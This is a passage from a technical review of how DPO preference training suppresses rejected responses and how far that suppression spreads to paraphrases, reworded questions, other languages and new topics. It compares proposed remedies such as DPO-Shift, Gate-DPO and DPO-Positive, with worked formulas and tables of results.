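The rejected answer loses more than half its probability, but its paraphrase "Certainly" becomes about 1.26 times as likely. "Nope", a paraphrase of the preferred answer, gains by exactly the same factor, so training has not made the implicit reward favor either paraphrase. Razin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training if none of the test tokens appeared as responses in the training data.

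The total probability of saying yes still falls in this example, from 0.85 to about 0.59, even though one paraphrase becomes more likely, because the rejected wording accounted for most of that probability. With long responses, each wording has a tiny share of the total, so a developer couldn't count on rejecting one wording to make the behaviour less common.

For longer responses, the effect is a sum over pairs of positions, like the one behind the CHES score. If the new response has token $a$ where the model's predictions are $p$, and the training response has token $b$ where the predictions are $q$, the coefficient on the inner product of their hidden states is

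$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - q_a - p_b + \sum_t p_t\, q_t$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Terms for the preferred response are added to the new response's reward, and terms for the rejected response are subtracted from it.

Suppose that after "about 90% of the brain lies", the model predicts "idle" with probability 0.6, "unused" with 0.3 and "busy" with 0.1, and that the new response has reached the same point. The sum of products is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If training penalizes "idle", the coefficients are:

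- for "idle", 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.46 = 0.26
- for "unused", 0 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.46 = −0.44
- for "busy", 0 − 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.46 = −0.24

Training penalizes this response, so the signs reverse. "Idle" becomes less likely, and "unused" gains more log-probability than "busy" only because it was already more likely. The formula doesn't account for meaning. But words with similar meanings are often likely in the same places, so the words that gain most from a penalty may well be synonyms of the penalized word.

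The analysis assumes that the hidden states stay fixed. When they can change, training can affect words with similar unembeddings together. *Unintentional Unalignment* found that training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" also made other variants of "Yes" more likely. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments, and the implicit reward still generalized poorly to new wordings, so letting the hidden states change did not remove the problem. It may have reduced it, which would help explain why the UltraFeedback score was above 0.5.

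They also rule out some competing explanations, including that the implicit reward does badly because the model must be able to write a good response as well as recognize one. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to distinguish routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start from routes that do not. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model wrote no valid routes. An implicit reward depends only on relative changes in probability, and an answer can become many times more likely while remaining too rare to appear.

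### How probability can spread when ranking fails

Evidence about suppression shows whether a paraphrase of the rejected response has become less likely, while evidence about ranking shows only whether it has lost more log-probability than a paraphrase of the preferred response. Suppose the log-probability of the rejected response's paraphrase falls by 20. The implicit reward ranks the two paraphrases correctly if the preferred response's paraphrase falls by 10 and incorrectly if it falls by 30, although the rejected response's paraphrase has become equally unlikely in both cases.

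This removes only part of the apparent conflict. Ren and Sutherland found that rephrasings of rejected responses fell faster than those of preferred ones, which means that the implicit reward ranked them correctly on average, but an average can hide many individual failures. Suppose the difference between the two changes is normally distributed across pairs. An accuracy of 0.579, as on the UltraFeedback paraphrases, then corresponds to an average difference of only 0.2 standard deviations in the right direction. Over 500 prompts, the standard error of the average would be about 0.045 standard deviations, so a difference of 0.2 would be clearly visible in a chart of averages. A developer looking at that chart would see the effect spreading consistently to paraphrases, even though the difference would go the wrong way for 42% of individual pairs.

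The studies also differ in ways that could affect how much the effect spreads. Ren and Sutherland tracked paraphrases of responses in the training data, whereas Razin and colleagues paraphrased UltraFeedback responses to prompts outside the training data. Razin and colleagues tested paraphrases after training prompts only in the agreement test, which used a handful of fixed wordings.

Given these results, rejecting one wording probably makes its close paraphrases less likely on average, partly because they share words with it and partly because the model represents them similarly. The effect weakens as the wording changes more, and some paraphrases probably become more likely. It is unknown how much of the average drop comes from shared meaning alone, because the texts that shared a meaning usually also shared words or a writer.

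### What a decisive experiment would need

An experiment could separate wording from meaning by varying them independently. For the rejected response "Yes, about 90% of the brain lies idle", four test responses would do this:

| | Mostly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Yes, about 90% of the brain sits idle." | "That's right, people leave nine-tenths of it unused." |
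| Opposite meaning | "No, none of the brain lies idle." | "People make use of virtually every region." |

If suppression depends on wording, both responses in the left column should lose more probability than those in the right. If it depends on meaning, the responses in the top row should lose more than those in the bottom. The test responses should come from several sources, including people and the model under study, so that the effect of one writer's style isn't mistaken for the effect of similarity. The responses should be of similar length, and researchers should report changes per token as well as in total.

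Training a second copy of the model on the same pairs with the labels reversed would control for the general decline in likelihood. Any fall that does not depend on which response is preferred, including one due to style or length, should be similar in both copies, so subtracting one copy's changes from the other's would largely remove it. Training further copies only to raise the preferred response or only to lower the rejected one would show which of the two causes the spread to paraphrases. Those copies would need to change the likelihood of the trained response by similar amounts, or a larger change to that response could be mistaken for wider spread.

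Log-probabilities of selected test responses would not show how often the model produces the behaviour. To measure that rate, researchers could begin with a false claim that the model endorses often, say in 40% of its answers, and sort its answers by wording. They would use only some of the wordings as rejected responses and keep the rest out of training. After training, they would sample again from the same prompts and have a person or another model classify the answers. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the standard error on a rate of 40% is about 1.5 percentage points, so even a modest change would be detectable.

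If the wordings left out of training became rarer at the same rate as the rejected ones, training would have suppressed the false claim itself. If their share of the answers stayed the same, training would have suppressed only the rejected wordings. If their share grew, the model would be making the same false claim in other words.

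## Does suppression reach new questions, languages and topics?

People rarely ask a question in the exact words of a training prompt. A new prompt changes the hidden states from which the model computes its response, so an answer that training has made unlikely after one question may still be likely after another. As with paraphrases of a response, the spread of suppression depends on how strongly the gradients overlap, and researchers have to measure that spread.

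### Reworded questions after an edit

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024) treated it as a preference problem, with the new answer as the preferred response and the model's current answer as the rejected one. Their method, KDPO, regenerates the current answer every eight training steps. It computes the probability of each token in both answers given the preceding words of the new answer. The softmax terms therefore cancel at every position, as they do for one-token responses, and any token the two answers share at the same position drops out of the loss.

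They made 100 edits in a row, then scored the model on four measures, two of which show how far an edit spreads. Edit success covers the trained questions and rewordings of them. Portability covers questions that involve the fact less directly, by using another name for the subject, reversing the relation or requiring one more step of reasoning. For example, if an edit changes Lionel Messi's birthplace to Milan, a reversed question might ask which footballer was born there.

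The table averages results over four datasets, or three for portability. FT-M trains the model to imitate the new answer without penalizing the old one.

| Model | Edit success, KDPO | Edit success, FT-M | Portability, KDPO | Portability, FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.8 | 93.1 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.2 | 87.7 | 40.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 91.1 | 80.0 | 37.2 | 38.3 |

Edit success combines accuracy on the trained and reworded questions, so the gap between them is unknown. But if the score is a simple average of the two, Llama-2-7B's 92.8 means it got at least 85.6% of the reworded questions right, since it can't have scored above 100% on the trained ones. Portability is 40 to 54 points lower than edit success under KDPO. Penalizing the old answer clearly improved portability only for Llama-3-8B, and the two methods also differ in other ways.

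These scores measure whether the model gives the new answer, not whether it has stopped giving the old one. In one standard DPO edit, meant to change the answer for Anthony Delon's mother from "ida Delon" to "Alma Delon", the edited model answered "Anthonyida Delon". A model that fails a related question may have gone back to the old answer or produced something else.

### Reworded questions after forgetting

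Experiments on forgetting test suppression more directly because they check whether the model still gives the old answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used DPO to make the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 Mini forget facts about ten subjects from the RWKU benchmark. On the benchmark's two original sets of questions, the model still gave 31.9% and 28.2% of the answers it was trained to forget. The researchers then reworded the questions and also added questions about other facts as context. When they took the worst result for each fact across these versions, the rates were 48.2% and 42.0%.

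Some of that increase would occur even if rewording had no systematic effect, because each extra version gives the model another chance to produce the answer. If it had an independent 31.9% chance on each of two versions, it would give the answer at least once 53.6% of the time. Results for the same fact are probably correlated, which would make this effect smaller. The comparison is good evidence that a single wording overstates forgetting, but it doesn't measure how much weaker suppression is on a typical rewording.

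The rewordings in such tests also tend to stay close to the originals. *SAUL* (2026) checked 1,017 reworded questions from TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity in meaning to the originals averaged 0.929, and a measure of how many words the two versions share in the same order averaged 0.499. A reworded question must still identify the author, usually by name. If forgetting carries over to it, the cause could be the shared meaning, the shared words or just the name.

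A small gap between original and reworded questions can also mean that training has damaged the model, since a model that produces nonsense won't give the targeted answer however the question is worded. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), NPO, the method that pushes down the true answer without a preferred response, scored close to 100 for forgetting with both original and reworded prompts, but below 5 on items the models were supposed to keep. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* gives a similar example with Yi-34B, a text model. After NPO, its answers shared almost no words with the original model's answers, both on the targeted subject (an overlap score of 0.019) and on unrelated general knowledge (0.016). On the targeted subject, its responses collapsed into runs of punctuation and nonsense.

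NPO can also have milder unintended effects. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned English and Dutch models on literary works and then used NPO to make them forget some of those works. The models' text became less similar to both the works they were supposed to forget and the works they were supposed to keep, by about the same amount. So to interpret a result on reworded questions, we also need results on nearby questions whose answers should not have changed.

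Suppression seems to weaken further when a question gets at the fact in a different way. *OFMU* (2025) reports that forgetting with NPO was worse on TOFU questions that required two or three steps of reasoning, and on questions in a second language that asked for an answer in English. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) tested a range of forgetting methods on Llama-2-7B, using questions that reversed the relation, replaced the subject or were one step removed from the fact. Most of the methods performed poorly on all three types. These results agree with the low portability scores after editing.

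### Toxicity in other languages

Text in another language may share almost no words with the training pairs, which makes it a good test of whether suppression depends on wording. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six multilingual models with the same English preference pairs that Lee and colleagues had used to make GPT-2 less toxic. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that tend to draw out toxic text, and sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 was toxic:

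| Model | Parameters trained | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% |

Li and colleagues think the larger models improved less because training adjusted so few of their parameters. The models' text also became somewhat less predictable to a separate language model, a sign of lower fluency. But the larger BLOOM model did about as well as before on general tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, so DPO had not broadly damaged its ability in other languages.

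Li and colleagues attribute the spread across languages to neurons that are active in several languages. Using a probe trained only on English comments, they found 36 active neurons in mGPT whose value vectors point in the toxic direction. Several of these vectors promote words for the same concept in many languages, such as "sex", "sexo" and the Russian equivalent. The neurons were active on toxic prompts in many of the languages before DPO and less active in all of them afterwards. When they lowered the activations of these 36 neurons directly, without DPO, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

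That intervention shows that a few neurons can control toxicity in many languages. It is weaker evidence that DPO reduces toxicity through them, because the experimenters chose how far to lower the activations. In the patching experiments by Yang, Sondej and colleagues, lower activation of toxic neurons accounted for at most 24% of DPO's effect. They did not test mGPT, but their results suggest that the 36 neurons may be a small part of a much wider change, which could still be multilingual.

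Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Dutch, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. To predict these differences, Li and colleagues took 200 toxic prompts with translations and measured how often they could match a prompt in another language to its English version using mGPT's hidden states. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages where the matching was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.73. However, the languages closest to English also share its alphabet and many related words, and the four languages with the smallest falls had the least text in mGPT's original training data. Any of these factors could contribute to the correlation.

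The drop may also have come partly from DPO teaching the models to write neutral prose, since the preferred responses continued sentences from Wikipedia. In the examples Li and colleagues print, mGPT continues a violent English threat with "she said, according to the release". Its Spanish continuation also turns into a news report, about a president confirming some deaths. If this is common, part of what transferred to other languages was a style the training favoured.

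Other behaviours carry over less well. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious instructions had limited effects across languages, even in Chinese, which is well represented in training data. *OFMU*'s result for forgotten facts is another exception. Toxicity may be an unusually easy case because a toxic continuation depends heavily on a group of related words that the model represents together. Li and colleagues could also test only languages with a fair amount of training data, because of the toxicity classifier they used, and they did not examine culture-specific toxicity.

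### Comfort in place of advice

Preference training can also change behaviours that it has not been shown to target. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested whether models give practical help when someone asks for it. In one of their 230 scenarios, an uninsured person newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes is frightened and doesn't know how to pay for insulin. A response fails if little would remain once a rater mentally removed the comforting sentences.

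They ran the scenarios on three published versions of OLMo-2 7B: the base model, the model after SFT and the model after DPO. These are the failure rates:

| Scenario | What counts as a failure | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical obstacle and distress | Comfort with little practical help | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Practical obstacle only | Encouragement that ignores the obstacle | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
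| Neither | Comfort with little practical help | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Distress only | Unrequested problem-solving | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |

In the first row, the failure rate is the same before and after SFT, but many individual results changed. Ariel and Laban's significance test for this comparison implies that 14 of the 65 scenarios went from failing to passing after SFT and another 14 went from passing to failing. The base model's responses were often incoherent, so many of its failures probably had little to do with comfort. The SFT model also gave some incoherent or non-conversational responses, which Ariel and Laban think explains its 13.8% failure rate in scenarios with neither an obstacle nor distress. That rate fell to zero after DPO, so part of the 38.5-point drop in the first row may also come from more coherent writing.

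Two language models judged these responses. To check their judgements, Ariel and Laban scored 25 responses from each version themselves. The sample covered all four kinds of scenario and deliberately included many likely failures. By the two raters' average scores, 24% of the base model's responses failed, compared with 32% of the SFT model's and 4% of the DPO model's. The drop after DPO is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the automated judges, although the human sample is small.

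How far suppression must have spread to cause the drop depends on what the preference pairs contained. If many of them rejected a comforting reply in favour of a practical one, DPO taught the behaviour directly and the model only applied it to new questions. If few did, the change must have spread from something else, such as a general preference for detailed answers. Ariel and Laban compared finished models without varying the preference data, so their experiment can't distinguish these cases. Repeating the training without any pairs about emotional support or personal advice would settle the question.

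A model that had learned to recognize what each person wanted should also have given less unrequested advice to people who only wanted comfort. That failure was about as common after DPO (12 of 35 scenarios, up from 11), while every failure that involved too little practical content became rarer. This looks more like a broad shift toward coherent, practical responses than a better sense of when people want practical help. The shift would be a side effect of whatever the preference pairs rewarded, and it helped in three of the four kinds of scenario.

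### Topics that a prompt forbids

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, tested whether suppression spreads to new topics when the preference pairs explicitly target the behaviour. They wanted a chatbot to avoid any topic its instructions forbid. For example, an assistant for applicants to British universities might be told not to discuss American ones. Models often fail at this, and naming the forbidden topic can make them more likely to mention it.

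The researchers generated 162,000 conversations from about 2,500 pairs of contrasting topics, such as Nike and Adidas. In each conversation, the chatbot's last reply mentioned the forbidden topic. The model that had written the conversation then criticized this reply and rewrote it without the topic. The original reply became the rejected response and the rewrite the preferred one. They trained two OpenHermes models with DPO and tested them on pairs of topics that were not in the training data. The table shows how often each model's reply mentioned the topic:

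| Model | No instruction | Instruction to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B, before DPO | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B, after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B, before DPO | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B, after DPO | 34% | 15% |

DPO roughly halved mentions of a topic when an instruction forbade it, and had no effect when there was no instruction. GPT-4 did the scoring and agreed with two human raters on 94.5% and 98.5% of a sample. The suppression therefore reached new topics, but only when the instruction was present, as the developers intended. This means that training on a rejected response can teach a model something about how a reply relates to its prompt, in addition to making the reply's words less likely.

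Because the test topics were new, the unchanged rate without an instruction doesn't show whether the model came to mention the topics in the rejected training responses less often. A model could have learned the general rule and also become less likely to mention Adidas. Testing the training topics without any instruction would have settled this. Castricato and colleagues also leave for future work whether the effect extends to a whole category of topics or to several forbidden topics at once.

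### Wording, meaning or a shared direction

Shared wording predicts these results poorly. DPO on English pairs reduced toxicity in Chinese and Russian, which share very few tokens with English. Shared meaning predicts the results better but also fails in important cases. A reversed question is about the same fact as the trained question, but edits and forgetting carry over to it much less reliably. A reply that mentions a forbidden topic means the same thing with or without an instruction, but DPO suppressed it only when the instruction was present.

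The explanation that best fits the evidence is that suppression spreads through similarity in the model's hidden states. An update can affect a response to a new prompt when the new hidden states resemble those from training, because the gradients then overlap. This would explain why toxicity fell most in languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. It would also explain why training can spread the opposite of the intended effect, as when Razin and colleagues' refusal training made models refuse less often.

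Two studies of forgetting suggest that differently worded questions can share such a direction. As described earlier, Peleg and colleagues took the hidden state for a question and subtracted the hidden state for the same question without the identifying name. On one measure of how widely the hidden states scatter, known and unknown subjects differed by 3.50 standard deviations after this subtraction, compared with 0.92 without it. Much of the raw hidden state apparently reflects the question's wording, and removing that part makes the direction for the subject clearer.

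*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that suppresses facts without preference training, by shifting the model's hidden states along chosen directions as it runs. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, suppression was equally strong on original and reworded questions. It became weaker on both when the researchers calculated the directions from a reworded version of the text to be forgotten, so the directions depended partly on that text's wording.

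Wording and meaning both shape the hidden states, so they are better treated as causes of internal similarity than as alternatives to it. "A shared direction" can explain almost any result after the fact. It becomes a useful prediction only if researchers measure the similarity independently and compare it with how far suppression spreads. Li and colleagues did this for languages and found a correlation of 0.73, which means their measure accounts for about half of the variation between languages. The experiments on knowledge editing, advice and forbidden topics included no such measurement, so a shared direction remains a conjecture there.

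## Can training suppress the rejected response and spare the rest?

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO that aim to make the rejected response less likely without also making good text less likely. Each change assumes a particular cause for the damage, so its results also test that assumption. Making the rejected response more likely before DPO begins should help if squeezing is the cause, while pushing the rejected response down less strongly, or the preferred one up more strongly, should help if overlapping gradients are.

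### Training on the rejected responses first

Ren and Sutherland propose the seemingly counterproductive remedy of running supervised fine-tuning on both responses in each pair before ordinary DPO. This makes the rejected responses likely before DPO penalizes them. Because both responses in common datasets are often reasonable answers, the extra fine-tuning should also raise the probability of a wider range of acceptable text.

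The probabilities changed as the squeezing account predicts. The model's predictions became less concentrated than with the usual procedure, as described earlier, and the other tracked responses lost probability more slowly. To compare answers, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned one model with the rejected responses and one without, for two epochs each, and gave both the same DPO training. ChatGPT and Claude 3 then chose between the two models' answers. These are the win rates of the model that had also trained on rejected responses:

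| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extended model starts slightly behind, presumably because it has learned to imitate worse answers, and moves ahead during DPO, but its lead shrinks by the sixth epoch. Some of its advantage may come from the extra text, since it was fine-tuned on two responses per prompt instead of one. Fine-tuning a third model on additional responses that DPO never penalizes would test this.

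*Gradient-Gated DPO* later tried the remedy on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of unrelated text fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6, but that of the preferred response fell about as much as before (12.2 versus 11.9). The two explanations together can account for this difference. Squeezing lowers the probability of text in general, and it is weaker when the rejected response starts out more likely. The overlap between the two responses' gradients lowers the probability of the preferred response in particular, and changing the starting point does not necessarily remove that overlap.

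### A smaller weight on the rejected response

Yang and colleagues target the overlap directly. Their method, DPO-Shift, multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - f\,\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The ratio of the rejected weight to the preferred weight, $d_l/d_w$, is now $f$ instead of 1. In the earlier example, with gradients of lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, an $f$ of 0.95 makes little difference to a single step. The preferred response falls by 0.52 instead of 0.60, and the margin grows by 1.68 instead of 1.80.

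The small change has a larger effect over a whole run. If both log-probabilities fall by 100, the DPO loss doesn't change. With an $f$ of 0.95, the same fall lowers the quantity in brackets by 5 and raises the loss. With an $f$ of 1.05, the quantity rises by 5, so training can keep lowering the loss by making both responses less likely. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B with an $f$ of 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. With an $f$ of 0.99, held-out preferred responses became clearly more likely than under DPO, and the share of pairs ranked correctly hardly changed. These results suggest that much of the harm from DPO occurs because its loss doesn't change when both responses become less likely together.

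The protection usually has a price. Yang and colleagues compare one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same starting point. Apart from positive factors, the preferred response gains

$$(1-f)\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

and a smooth measure of how well the model ranks the pair changes by

$$(1-f)\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

For the fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, the inner product was positive for most test pairs, and the second expression was negative for 81.7% of them. Lowering $f$ therefore tends to both protect the preferred response and weaken the separation.

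DPO-Shift's effect on answer quality is less clear. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4o graded out of 10, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO. With DPO-Shift it scored 6.12 at an $f$ of 0.5, 6.74 at 0.9 and 6.44 at 0.95. The low score at 0.5 fits the predicted harm from too little separation. On Qwen 2-7B, no fixed $f$ beat DPO's 6.88, but an $f$ that rose from 0.95 to 1 during training scored 7.04. Of the 16 settings, seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen, so the best scores may be partly due to chance.

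Yang and colleagues also report perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. On held-out preferred responses, perplexity was 4.5 with an $f$ of 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO. This large difference mainly confirms that the method makes preferred responses more likely, as it was designed to.

### Weakening the push when the response is already unlikely

DPO-Shift applies the same weight to every pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* instead reduces the weight only when the rejected response has become improbable. Its method, Gate-DPO, replaces $f$ with a gate that it computes separately for each pair:

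$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s-\tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ summarizes the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$ determines how sharply the gate closes. In the sequence-level version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $\tau$ is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 50. The gate is then 0.99 when the mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and about 0.02 when it is 0.02. A token-level version sets $s$ to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, so the gate depends on the least likely tokens.

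The gate also prolongs the upward push on the preferred response. It makes the margin in the loss look smaller, so the weight on the pair shrinks more slowly. The weight did shrink more slowly in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

The paper compares several remedies on the same small Pythia model. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the model before DPO:

| Method | What it alters | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated text | Margin |
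|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses | Starting point | −12.2 | −23.3 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
| DPO-Shift | Weight on the rejected response, all pairs | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 | 14.8 |
| IPO | Stops at a target margin | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Adds a target for each response | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO (sequence-level) | Weight on the rejected response, pair by pair | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

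Under DPO, unrelated text lost slightly more log-probability than the rejected response did. Gate-DPO was more selective. The rejected response fell by 7.3, less than a third as far as under DPO but about five times as far as unrelated text. That fall still makes the response about 1,500 times less likely. The comparison with unrelated text is imperfect because those texts include scrambled words, which nobody needs a model to preserve, and because the figures are totals, so longer texts can fall further.

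Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Based on the changes in the two responses, the margin for fine-tuning on both should be 11.1. In a separate test of the threshold, supposedly with the same amount of training, the preferred response fell by only 4.8 under DPO and rose by 3.5 with Gate-DPO. The direction of the effect is the same, but its size is uncertain.

The method also probably doesn't work mainly by detecting improbable responses. Cal-DPO, which has no such detector, protected the preferred response almost as well. It adds penalties that pull the preferred response's log-probability toward a gain of 5 and the rejected one's toward a fall of 5. The token-level gate can't fall below 0.44 at its default settings and averaged about 0.6 during training, yet it raised the preferred response's log-probability by 1.3. Any method that stops the rejected response from falling very far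 may have much the same effect. A fixed weight of 0.6 on every pair would be a good test of this, because the DPO-Shift baseline in this comparison used a weight that changed during training.

Gate-DPO made the preferred response more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On LLaMA-7B, however, DPO had done little damage, and the token-level gate left the rejected response slightly more likely than before training (+0.08, compared with −0.88 under DPO). The gate had weakened the downward push on the rejected response so much that the upward push on the preferred response also raised the probability of the rejected one.

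The evidence on answer quality is limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 prompts and chose the one closer in meaning to a reference answer. Across 32 comparisons, the gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time. With 30 prompts, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Every comparison used the same prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with independent prompts. In one case, the judge rejected a more fluent but off-topic answer in favor of a DPO answer that described the sea as "flat" more than 50 times.

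### Setting the weights from the gradients

If overlapping gradients are the problem, training should be able to use those gradients to balance the upward push on the preferred response against the downward push on the rejected one. Chen and colleagues do this with reward calibration, which keeps the ratio of the rejected weight to the preferred weight near the middle of the disentanglement band. It multiplies the upward push by a factor and divides the downward push by the same factor. In the worked example, the factor is the square root of 2, which lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.5.

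Computing the full gradient of each response at every step would be slow, so Chen and colleagues estimate the gradients' lengths from the output layer and average them over recent steps. Calibration increased the training time for Mistral-7B from 11 hours to about 11.4. In models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, calibrated training more often lowered the probability of the rejected response without steadily lowering that of the preferred one. This result supports the band as a description of training, because the method changes only the balance between the two pushes.

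On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, calibration raised the average score of Mistral-7B trained with DPO from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated score looks like it came from a failed run or evaluation. The model got 22.7% on ARC, where guessing among four options would score about 25%, yet it solved 37.6% of school mathematics problems, almost as many as the calibrated model. A second uncalibrated model, trained with DDRO, got exactly the same scores on ARC and two other benchmarks. For the other five objectives on Mistral-7B, calibration changed the average by between −0.05 and +0.39 points. For DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, it added 0.48 points.

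The benefit was clearer on open-ended questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, calibrated DPO on Pythia-2.8B had a length-controlled win rate of 70.6% over the uncalibrated version. For DIL-BCE, which already kept the two responses well separated, the win rate was 51.4%. These two results fit the expectation that a remedy for entangled gradients should help most where the entanglement is worst.

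*ACPO* takes a different approach for models that handle images and text. It sets a target for the gap between the two implicit rewards, in proportion to the combined length of the responses, and weakens the push on the rejected response once the gap exceeds the target. With a target of $\delta$ per token, the weight is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\beta\Delta(y_w) - \delta\,(n_w+n_l)}{\beta\Delta(y_l)}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1}$$

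For responses of 20 and 30 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the target is 5. If the preferred reward is +1 and the rejected reward is −10, the gap of 11 exceeds the target, and the weight is (1 − 5)/(−10) = 0.4. If the rejected reward were only −3, the formula would give 1.33, but the limit cuts this to 1, so the step is the same as in DPO.

A good caption and a bad caption for an image often name many of the same objects. Penalizing the bad one may therefore make the model less confident about what is in the picture, so that it relies on phrases that are common in text. *ACPO* reports that its method stopped the decline in the preferred reward on InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also reports generally better results than DPO and other baselines on tests of hallucination and general ability.

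### Holding the preferred response in place

A developer can leave the rejected side alone and protect the preferred response directly. Pal and colleagues, who had blamed displacement on pairs that differ by only a few words, proposed DPO-Positive. It adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\,-\Delta(y_w))]\big)$$

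DPO-Positive works like ordinary DPO while the preferred response's probability is above its starting value. Once the probability drops below that value, the upward push on the preferred response becomes $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. With a $\lambda$ of 1, the rejected response has half the weight of the preferred one, as in DPO-Shift with an $f$ of 0.5. DPO-Positive makes this change only for pairs whose preferred response has fallen below its starting probability, so it should reduce separation less in other pairs.

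An added supervised term pushes up the probability of the preferred response whether or not it has fallen. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this term worked less well than filtering the data by CHES score, even though the preferred strings became less likely after filtering. Keeping the preferred string likely is therefore not necessary for good behaviour, nor is it the most effective way to get it. Too strong a supervised term can also raise the probability of the rejected response, as happened with CPO.

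### Changing the optimizer or the data

Luo and colleagues kept the same loss but switched the optimizer to sharpness-aware minimization, which briefly moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. With this optimizer, the models' most confident responses did not gain probability. The squeezing and curvature explanations both predict this result, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

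On-policy sampling changes the data instead. Ren and Sutherland suggest that on-policy DPO often does better than off-policy DPO because it penalizes text the model is more likely to produce. They also suggest that several DPO variants help by accident, because they limit the downward push or apply it to likelier responses. The drawback of on-policy sampling is that two samples from one model can be very similar.

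One possible compromise is to have the model write the rejected response under worse conditions. For image descriptions, *ACPO* used GPT-4o's answers as the preferred responses. The model being trained wrote the rejected ones, in some cases by continuing the opening of the preferred answer, with or without the image. The rejected text should then be fairly likely under the model, but withholding the image can cause errors.

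When the preferred and rejected responses share an opening, DPO's upward and downward pushes on those words cancel, but any method that gives the rejected response a smaller weight leaves a net upward push. This helps if the opening is correct, as it should be when it comes from the preferred answer. But if both responses begin with the same mistake, the model learns to make that mistake more often.

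### Do the remedies spare bad paraphrases too?

These remedies aim to protect text outside the pair, but that text includes paraphrases of the rejected response. The worked example shows the risk. It uses the same invented gradients as before, and the last column triples the step size so that the margin grows as much as under DPO:

| Response | DPO | Rejected weight halved | Halved, with a triple step |
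|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Paraphrase of the preferred | −0.84 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Unrelated text | −0.96 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| Paraphrase of the rejected | −1.86 | −0.18 | −0.54 |
| Rejected | −2.40 | −0.40 | −1.20 |

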